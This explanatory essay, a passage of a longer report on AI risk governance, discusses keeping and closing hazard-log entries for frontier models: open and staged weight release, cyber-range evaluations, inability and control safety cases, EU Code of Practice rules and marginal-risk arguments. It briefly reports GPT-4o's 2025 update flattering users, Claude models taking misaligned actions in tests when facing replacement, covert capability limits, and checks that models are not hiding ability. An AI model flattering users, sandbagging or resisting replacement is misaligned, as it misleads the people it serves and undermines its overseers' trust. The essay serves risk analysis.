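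Suppose a provider closes the hazard log entry on network intrusion for a hosted model in February because its filters and bans keep misuse low. In June, another company publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. The provider's controls still work on its own service, so its judgement about the hosted model may still be correct. But intruders it turns away can now use the other model, so the networks the entry was meant to protect are less safe. The provider therefore needs to record whether it accepted the risk from its own service or the total risk to those networks. If its decision relied on intruders having no comparable model elsewhere, the release of one should be a trigger for reopening the entry.

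An open-weight model can also weaken the controls on a closed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to find flaws in a closed model by studying a similar open-weight model, without the closed model's provider watching them.

Cost also matters for an entry about an unskilled person. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models on that exercise, but about 70 attempts with it would cost as much as one with a closed model.

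AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before others get similar abilities without the safeguards.

### The case for open weights

Developers can't recall an open-weight model because they don't control the copies other people run, but this lack of control also attracts some users. AISI counts it as a benefit that providers "can't change or deprecate" a model that someone already runs. A hospital with its own copy can keep patient records on its premises, and the provider can't alter a tool the hospital has tested. Because the hospital controls the configuration, some entries in its own hazard log can be easier to close. The developer's misuse entries stay just as hard to close, since they cover everyone else's copies.

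Open weights also allow more people to look for hazards. Tse and colleagues point out that outside researchers can check a developer's claims, study the model's internal workings and test it with the tools attackers would use. An entry for an open-weight model may therefore rest on better evidence than an entry for a model that only its provider can examine. The developer can use what outsiders find to improve its next model, though it can't force a correction on existing copies. Open release also lets people adapt models to languages and professions that large companies neglect, and leaves a few firms with less power.

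Releasing model weights also has some benefits for defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release also quoted there, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Epoch AI's Firefox result supports Papadatos on speed, since the model produced attacks before users had the fixes. It doesn't show how much defenders gain from using the same models to find flaws first.

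Supporters also argue that one more open model adds little risk when similar models are already public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to monitor them and act as capabilities grew. That conclusion concerned much weaker models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reasonably objects to treating open-weight models as a single class, because even the most downloaded ones differ greatly in capability. Many could not carry out a network intrusion under any realistic conditions. Its warning that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety goes slightly too far, because that absence is some evidence about the models already in use, though little about more capable ones.

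### Staged release

A developer can also widen access in stages and publish the weights last, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit security flaws, and used the time to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai let selected security partners try the model first, then widened access through its own servers before releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

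Until it releases the full weights, the developer can watch how people use the model, correct faults and change its plans. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could first let customers fine-tune the model on its servers and see what they train it to do. It could also release only part of the model and keep the rest on its servers, though this slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily outsiders could reconstruct the missing part.

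Early stages of a release may reveal less about deliberate misuse than about accidents, because someone who plans to misuse a model has good reason to wait if they know the weights will be out in two weeks. Two weeks is also a short time for finding unexpected abilities. Epoch AI published its Firefox report about two months after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai's partners may already have known about the ability it described, in which case the delay gave defenders time more than it informed the decision to release.

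A staged release is most useful if the developer is willing to stop before the last stage. Before publishing the weights, the developer should reopen each hazard entry whose controls depend on its servers and assess the risk without those controls. If that risk is unacceptable, the developer can keep the model hosted and still give outside researchers supervised access.

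## New model versions

Providers keep changing the models they host. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, all under the same name. As with the radar cabinet, a signature covers only one version, so the signature on the intrusion entry doesn't cover next month's model. Some of the evidence behind an entry has little to do with the version, so restarting the hazard log with every update would repeat a lot of work unnecessarily. But copying every entry across would eventually carry over one that is false for the new version.

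### What carries over

For the intrusion entry, the evidence might divide like this:

| Evidence | Use for the next version | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| The damage an intrusion does, who attempts one, how well networks are defended | Carries over | Changes in the outside world |
| How well people of different skill do on the test tasks without a model | Carries over | New or altered tasks |
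| The test tasks | Carry over while they still separate weaker models from stronger ones | Scores near 100% |
| Filters and account bans on the provider's servers | Carry over as equipment, but need testing with the new model | Outputs that the filters were not built to catch |
| The model's scores and its trained refusals | Need testing again | Any change to the weights |

Providers of the most capable models can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code allows a similar division. A provider can use "model-independent information" for several models and need not repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. But if it deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for accepting the risk, it must complete a full new assessment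 before the change reaches the market. Further training, new tools and more computing per task can all be such changes.

Even reusable tests become less informative as models improve. AISI uses a set of short cyber tasks to compare models over time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a low token limit. Tasks that a model always solves can still show that the next version is capable, but not how much more capable it is.

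### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that it expected to be fairly subtle. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting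 flattery.

Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 2 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 1 point, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 1 point, so training pushes the model towards flattery. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a team that tries the changes one at a time won't see it.

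OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its published specification for the model discourages it, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results, and later called that decision wrong.

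The user trial was a poor check for this fault in particular. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. When a provider restores an earlier version, the evidence about that version applies again, so the provider can return to the old entries as long as the tools and settings around the model have not changed.

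OpenAI's account is early, comes from the company responsible, and doesn't isolate how much each change contributed, but it is still good evidence about testing. OpenAI's release-blocking safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so a hazard entry on intrusion would probably have been retested. An entry on emotional reliance, if there was one, would have carried over to the new version without a test. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behavioural faults and add tests for flattery. Those tests should catch the next flattering model, but other behaviours that aren't measured could still shift.

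### Two models called Mythos Preview

A log entry also needs to identify the exact version of a model, and a product name may not be enough. According to Epoch AI, people disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partly because Mythos Preview had two versions. Some of the published scores came from an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights that Anthropic saved during development), which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version that Anthropic released to participants in its Project Glasswing in April 2026 was much stronger.

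AISI tested two checkpoints of the same model on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The earlier checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. With samples this small, if the two were equally able, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five by chance. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never finished it. AISI concluded that a later iteration of the same model can meaningfully change an estimate of what the best models can do.

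If a provider had signed the intrusion entry for "Mythos Preview" based on the early results, the log would still have looked correct after the change because the name would still have matched. The entry should identify the exact weights, as the cabinet's entry identifies the hardware version.

### The inability argument in 2024

For several years developers could carry the intrusion entry over from one version to the next fairly easily, because no version came close to being dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument, known as inability, because it was the simplest and best understood, and because developers at the time largely relied on it, whether or not they said so.

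Their template breaks the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into claims narrow enough for test results to support. It first separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. For familiar attacks, the developer describes scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to cover at least the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

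The next step is to replace the scenario with tasks that a tester can run, such as capture-the-flag exercises. The developer also needs to know how well people do on these tasks without the model. The claim holds if the model doesn't raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next grade of attacker. The developer also has to show that the testers brought out the model's full ability and that the model was not hiding any of it.

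New kinds of attack can't be tested this way because nobody can list them. The template relies instead on the developer to watch for them, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. They also note that their claims are binary, whereas a real developer would be more confident of some than of others.

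The template is useful because it makes the assumptions visible, so a reviewer can check which of them still hold for each new version. The scenarios and the human scores may be reused for the next version, but the results can't be. Because the argument starts from the easiest scenario, the whole argument fails if a model becomes useful to a non-expert there, even if it can't help with anything harder.

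In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a safety case that covers only limited changes to a model. It allows for a year of expected improvement from scaffolds and prompts, and for some further training. The developer must prepare a new safety case once the model has used up either allowance. Buhl and colleagues expected developers of much more dangerous models to argue from safeguards instead.

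### From 16 steps to a hardened network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports the first complete solution of The Last Ones. Later tests, including one in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), show that other models quickly did the same.

| Model | Results published | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts completed |
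|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable American models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

These results come from tests against an easy target. The range has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its builders put there on purpose. AISI also starts the model inside the network. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given the model access, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

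AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and "was solved the first time we used it".

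Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond, lacked one of the usual Windows defences, and was much smaller and simpler than most real networks. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI calls its results a lower bound, because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

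Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. Progress over GPT-5.6 Sol was uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, but only GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy. A provider that retested only evasion would have concluded that little had changed.

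### When inability gives way to safeguards

OpenAI's own classifications moved in the same direction. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), it treated a model as High in cyber for the first time, as a precaution. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level, Critical. That interval doesn't measure how fast the models improved, because the levels depend on OpenAI's thresholds and judgement.

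The words "as a precaution" are important for the log. An inability argument fails once the developer can no longer show that the model is unable to do the task, even if nobody has shown that it is able. The argument may therefore fail because the tests are doubtful, as well as because the model is stronger.

Once that happens, the developer needs a different argument. Goemans and colleagues distinguish inability from control, the claim that safeguards stop the model doing harm, and from trustworthiness, the claim that a capable model will reliably behave well. For the intrusion entry, control is the natural replacement, because the danger comes from a person who intends harm. The developer now has to show how often its refusals, filters and bans fail against someone trying to get past them. AISI ran its range tests with safeguards off, so the results show how much is at stake when safeguards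 fail but don't measure how often they do.

Better models make hazard closure harder even if the safeguards stay equally strong. Suppose that safeguards fail in 1 attempt out of 100, and that the model then completes the intrusion 3 times in 10. The share of attempts that get working help is then 0.3%. If the next version completes the intrusion 6 times in 10, that share doubles to 0.6%, and the provider has to halve the failure rate of its safeguards to bring it back to 0.3%. These numbers are only an illustration, since success rates on a simulated range won't match those on real networks.

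A developer could try to keep the inability argument by conceding that the model can break into weakly defended networks and claiming only that it can't break into hardened ones with a security team on watch. Given the evidence from AISI and Irregular, that claim may still be true. But it supports a different entry, and the one about an unskilled person and any network would need safeguards either way. The inability argument suits small models better. A provider that sells a cheap, fast version alongside its flagship may well be able to show that this version can't carry out an intrusion.

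### How long an inability argument lasts

A developer can estimate how soon its models will outgrow the argument. Let *C* be the measured capability today, and suppose that the risk becomes unacceptable at *k* times that level. If capability doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has reached

C × 2^(t/d)

This equals *kC* when 2^(t/d) = *k*, so the argument lasts

t = d × log₂(k)

For example, if the best models can reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert two hours, and the danger level is eight hours, then *k* is 4 and the argument holds until the length of tasks models can complete has doubled twice.

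AISI provides several values for *d*, all based on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. It also calculated a doubling time from METR's software tasks, which was about 4 months with Mythos Preview included and 4.2 months without it.

| Danger level (*k*) | *d* = 8 months | *d* = 4.7 months | *d* = 4 months |
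|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the measured level | 8 months | 4.7 months | 4 months |
| 4 times | 16 months | 9.4 months | 8 months |
| 20 times | 34.6 months | 20.3 months | 17.3 months |

Each doubling of the margin adds only *d* months to the shelf life. The faster trend roughly halves the shelf life at every margin.

These trends track progress from one model to the next. AISI fits its curve to the most capable models at each date, and the weights of a model in service don't double in ability every few months. The formula therefore gives a date for the next version's entry, not for the present one's. The present entry can also fail, through better scaffolds, fine-tuning and the other changes described earlier. With *k* at 4 and *d* at 4.7, if a developer at the frontier releases a new version every three months, the entries for the versions at three, six and nine months could still rest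 on inability, and the entry for the one at twelve months could not. A developer that trails the frontier would have to work from its own models' position and rate of progress.

Real progress is also less smooth than the curve. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Only six tasks in its set take eight hours or more, and AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. The date is good enough for deciding when safeguards must be ready, but the developer still has to test each version before signing that version's entry.

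An error in the starting measurement can matter more than the choice of *d*. AISI bases its trend on tests with a low token limit, and it says these tests understate what the models can do. With no limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. A developer that started from the low-limit figure could calculate a shelf life of several months for an argument that was already false.

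### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code of Practice also has a formal rule that lets one model version rely on another's assessment. The rule applies to one risk at a time, so a new version could rely on an existing assessment for biological weapons and still need a full assessment for cyber risks.

The provider first needs a safe reference model. This model must either have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the rule was published, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider must also know enough about how the model works, and is presumed to know this about its own models.

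The new version then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new version scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the two, for example in tools or safeguards, could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially.

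A version that qualifies does not need independent outside testing for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the EU's AI Office. The provider still has to look for risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison.

This rule is sensible for a cheaper or smaller version of a model the provider has already assessed. It gives little help with a new flagship, which will normally score higher than its predecessor. It shouldn't give more, because the old evidence is weakest for such a model.

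The benchmark condition can miss improvements, however, when the older model already succeeds every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so a comparison of success rates would show no difference. Help Net Security gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many intrusions with the newer model. The provider would have to notice this under the third condition, or choose a benchmark that measures cost.

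The GPT-4o update suggests another limit of the rule. A similar update could easily meet the first two conditions if the provider foresaw no new scenario and had no benchmark for the behaviour that changed. The third condition covers only known differences and increases in risk that the provider could reasonably foresee. The GPT-4o update itself came before the rule, and flattery may not count as one of the large-scale risks that the rule covers.

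Small increases might also add up if each new version served as the reference for the next. The wording seems to prevent this. A reference model released after the rule must have completed the full assessment, so a version that used the exemptions to skip parts of it would not qualify. A provider would do well to compare every version with the last one it assessed in full.

If a reference model later loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a dangerous ability in it, every version that relied on it can no longer do so. The provider then has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. At the faster rates of progress, six months is most of the time that an inability argument with a fourfold margin stays valid. A provider that records which entries depend on each reference can reopen all the affected entries on the day a reference loses its status.

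## Entries that can be closed

Developers can still close many entries in the hazard log for a general-purpose model. A deployed model comes with a lot of ordinary software, and some of the hazards have causes as definite as the sharp edge on the radar cabinet. It is difficult to close those entries without also closing some that should stay open.

### A defect repaired and retested

Suppose a provider discovers that its misuse filter skips the requests that customers send in bulk overnight. The entry reads *requests sent through the batch service reach the model unfiltered*. Engineers route those requests through the filter, confirm that it catches known test cases, and add that test to the checks they run before every software release. They can then close the entry, because the fault was in ordinary code that they can inspect in full and that nobody outside the company can change.

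A fault in the weights is harder to close than a fault in code. If the model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the provider can train it on the correct dose and test it with many phrasings of the question, but a patient may still get a dangerous answer by using a phrasing nobody tested. The provider would do better to have the software look up doses in a checked table, so that the fix is in code rather than in the weights.

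The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a form of closure for serious incidents, which are "resolved" once the provider has taken measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. The provider must send a final report within 60 days after that. An incident can therefore be over while the hazard behind it stays open. For example, OpenAI ended the harm from the April update to GPT-4o by restoring the earlier version, but a later version could still flatter its users.

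### A tool or feature removed

A provider might have an entry that reads *the assistant sends emails from a customer's account without asking*. It can close the entry if it removes its email tool and checks that the model can no longer send anything. This is the closest equivalent to folding back the cabinet's edge, because no prompt can make a model use a tool that isn't there. But customers can connect their own email tools, so the entry should say that it covers only the provider's tool. The check matters too, because a fix may not be working yet, as was reported of X's block on editing photographs.

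A provider sometimes removes a feature that was itself a control. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic walked back the limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". If a provider drops such hidden limits altogether, it can close an entry about customers unknowingly getting worse answers, but it must reopen any entry that relied on the limits to reduce a risk.

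### A hosted model withdrawn

When a provider switches off a hosted model, nobody can misuse it through the provider's service. The provider can then close the entry *attackers use version 4 through our service to break into networks*, as long as the model stays off.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to block foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to let it evaluate the company's models, to share information about safeguards and to report vulnerabilities promptly. A log that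 closed the misuse entry in June would have been wrong once access returned. "Suspended" would have been a better status, with a new acceptance decision required before the model came back.

A provider may also have to withdraw a model in several places. McCann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services was due to return after access through Anthropic's own. A partner that runs a model in its own data centres may hold a copy of the weights, so the provider needs to confirm what each partner has done.

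Withdrawal leaves the weights in existence, and each kind of remaining copy needs its own entry:

| What remains | What would close the entry | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the provider's storage | Secure deletion of every copy | A backup that nobody recorded |
| Copies held by partners | Deletion, confirmed by each partner | A partner's records are incomplete |
| Copies already stolen | Nothing the provider can do alone | The provider may not know of the theft |

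Under the Code of Practice, a provider must monitor a model on the market until it retires the model. It must protect the weights for longer, until it has either made them publicly available or securely deleted them (Commitment 6). Publishing the weights ends that duty because no one needs to steal weights that anyone can download, but it makes the misuse entry much harder to close.

The code also asks providers to keep a secure registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. The registry is meant to track copies, and it would also help a provider show that it had deleted all of them. Providers must protect the weights against insiders, other attackers they expect, and at least outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A provider could meet that minimum and still lose the weights to a better-funded group, such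 as a state intelligence agency. The provider could not recall a stolen copy, just as the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall a download.

Anthropic has ruled out deleting many of its models. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), the company promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to make old models available again because some users value particular models, researchers can learn from old ones, and models might have morally relevant preferences about replacement, which it calls the most speculative reason. It also wants to discourage the kind of misaligned actions that some Claude models took in fictional tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

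Preservation also has safety benefits, because researchers can go back to an old model to study a fault, and a provider can restore an earlier version when a new one goes wrong. But as long as Anthropic keeps its promise, secure deletion can't close the entry on theft. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi asks what happens if the company ceases to exist, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over weights that nobody can yet release safely.

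A log should also distinguish "retired" from "withdrawn". Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives 5 January 2026 as the model's retirement date, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* says Opus 3 is an exception to the usual full shutdown because of its popularity.

### A hazard that doesn't apply

A team that copies a standard list of hazards into its log will include some that its model can't cause. For example, a model that outputs only text can't clone a voice, so the team can close *the model imitates a real person's voice* as not credible and give the reason. If the next version can output speech, that reason no longer holds.

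The same model could still write a script for a fraudulent phone call, or send text to a voice generator that a customer has connected. Those hazards need their own entries. To check whether an entry can be closed as "not applicable", a team can ask whether an outsider could make the hazard apply without the provider finding out. The absence of speech from a hosted text model's own outputs passes this test, because nobody can add it without the provider's help. Terms of service do not pass, since anyone can ignore them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game definitions and categories to reduce their regulatory burden, and "not applicable" is easy to game because it requires no further work.

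### No greater risk than models already available

A developer might also close the intrusion entry by arguing that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favors marginal risk over total risk for hazards that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

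An estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use. The second baseline allows the "boiling frog" dynamic, in which small increases in risk add up unnoticed.

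Releases that each pass a risk limit can still add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose there would be 100 serious intrusions a year without AI, and developers accept any release that adds no more than 10% to the current number. If ten releases each add 8%, they all pass, and the yearly number reaches about 216. If the limit were measured against the original 100, the second release would fail, because it brings the number to about 117. An absolute limit on each release doesn't solve this either, since ten releases that each add ten intrusions still double the total.

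*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a fixed baseline instead of a moving one. It first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. This keeps small increases from being absorbed into the baseline, though the baseline will become harder to estimate as fewer people work without AI. The method also doesn't suit hazards that have no earlier rate to compare with, such as an AI system escaping human control.

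#### Comparing with a competitor

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

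A company will struggle to show that it meets these conditions. It has to know what a competitor's model can do, though even its own model's capabilities are hard to measure, and it may not see all the competitor's safeguards. It also has to show that the total risk would stay about the same. Williams and colleagues argue that, for misuse, this requires that attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They think the last of these is unlikely because models may have complementary strengths.

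Being "no worse than what is available" is a poor reason to accept an accident risk. When a second model starts giving bad medical advice to its own users, more people get bad advice, however many the first was already harming. The comparison might support accepting some misuse risks, because an attacker who can already use one dangerous model may gain little from a second.

Marginal risk can also make a developer's own contribution look too small. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, objects that the concept has become an accepted excuse for unacceptable risks. A simple calculation supports this objection. If three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 87.5%. Without one of them, it is still 75%, so that developer's marginal risk is 12.5 percentage points, a quarter of its own 50% chance of causing a disaster.

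#### The code's exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice uses a comparison of this kind. It imposes no security duties on a provider for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is the most defensible use of the comparison because it concerns only theft, and a thief who wants a capable model would do better to download the public one.

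The exemption has some gaps. A model could be weaker overall than a public model but better at finding software flaws, and the text gives no method for comparing the two. A thief could also study a stolen copy to find ways past the safeguards on a version the provider still hosts. More models will become exempt as open-weight models improve. That may be reasonable for an old model whose weights a provider keeps in storage, and it lets the provider close the theft entry without deleting them.

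#### Whether the comparison closes the risk

A successful comparison shows that one developer adds little risk, but the networks may still be unsafe. If developer A closes its intrusion entry because B's model is available, B is left to manage the risk, and B may have closed its own entry by pointing to A. If B's model is open-weight, B can't withdraw it even if it accepts the responsibility. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of a similar result when companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, since each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

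Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all of them liable. Older industries also compare risks. A European transport rule, for example, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But an airline would be very unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

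A comparison would be less harmful if every developer also had to keep total risk below a fixed limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that every provider it reviewed scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could verify, which suggests that developers are far from meeting this condition.

A developer can therefore close the entry *our model gives intruders more help than the best downloadable model does*, as long as it has good evidence and names the other model. The same evidence doesn't justify closing the broader entry, *our model helps intruders*. Even the narrower entry may not stay closed. If the comparison was with a hosted model and its provider withdraws it, as happened temporarily with Fable 5, the developer's model may become the most dangerous one available. Later fine-tuning can also increase the harm from an open-weight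 release, so Tse and colleagues propose triggers for evaluating it again.

### Conditional closure

These closures all depend on conditions, so each entry's status in the log should include its conditions, in the form "closed for version V, in setting S, until date T or trigger X."

The version identifies the exact weights and software. The setting covers the users, tools, safeguards and computing budget that the team assessed. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a statistical model for estimating AI risk over time. It defines risk as expected harm over a specified period, so an estimate without a period is incomplete. The date could be based on how long an inability argument is expected to hold, or on the next planned review.

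The Code of Practice already requires providers to report something close to the trigger, namely the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and to update the report if one of them occurs. Many triggers are events in the provider's own work, such as restoring a withdrawn model or changing how requests reach the filter. The provider's release process can catch these, so the entry needs no attention until one occurs. If the trigger is an outside event, such as the release of a stronger open-weight model, someone has to keep watching for it, which makes the entry closer to monitored open than to closed.

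### The intrusion entry, rewritten

The running example can now become one broad entry with several narrower ones under it. The broad entry, *the model helps someone carry out a network intrusion*, stays open. The provider in this example has withdrawn version 4 of its model and now serves version 5 and a small, cheap model.

| Narrow entry | Status | What would reopen or close it |
|---|---|---|
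| Batch requests to version 5 skip the misuse filter | Closed: repaired and retested | Reopens if engineers change how requests reach the filter |
| The provider's network-scanning tool probes outside systems | Closed: tool removed | Reopens if the tool returns |
| Attackers use version 4 through the provider's service | Closed: model withdrawn everywhere | Reopens before any restoration |
| Someone steals the stored weights of version 4 | Open | Closes on secure deletion; needs a new assessment if a stronger model becomes public |
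| The small model completes an intrusion unaided, in the tested scaffold and budget | Closed for six months: shown not to apply | Reopens on the date, or after fine-tuning or a change of scaffold |
| Version 5 gives attackers more help than a named public model | Accepted for three months on comparison | Reopens on the date, or if version 5 gains new tools |
| Attackers get past version 5's safeguards and receive working help | Open | No closing date |

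The six-month and three-month periods are only illustrations. Most of the risk that originally worried people is in the last row, and closing the rows above it doesn't make that risk acceptable. The closures do narrow the remaining work. The team no longer has to consider the batch service, and anyone who proposes bringing back version 4 can find in the log which decision has to be made again.

### Whether closure is only a matter of wording

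One objection is that a team could close almost anything this way by describing it narrowly enough. It could split the intrusion hazard into 50 entries, close 49 small ones and report that 98% of its hazards are closed, even though the remaining entry might contain nearly all the danger.

The objection is right that a provider shouldn't report the percentage as a measure of safety, and it is also right about some of the entries. Changing "helps intruders" to "helps intruders more than another model does" turns an entry that can't be closed into one that can, but the danger to the networks stays the same. ASEMS also warns that if a team defines its hazards badly at the start, the need for a clear audit trail can make the records very difficult to maintain. It advises agreeing on a structure before anyone enters data.

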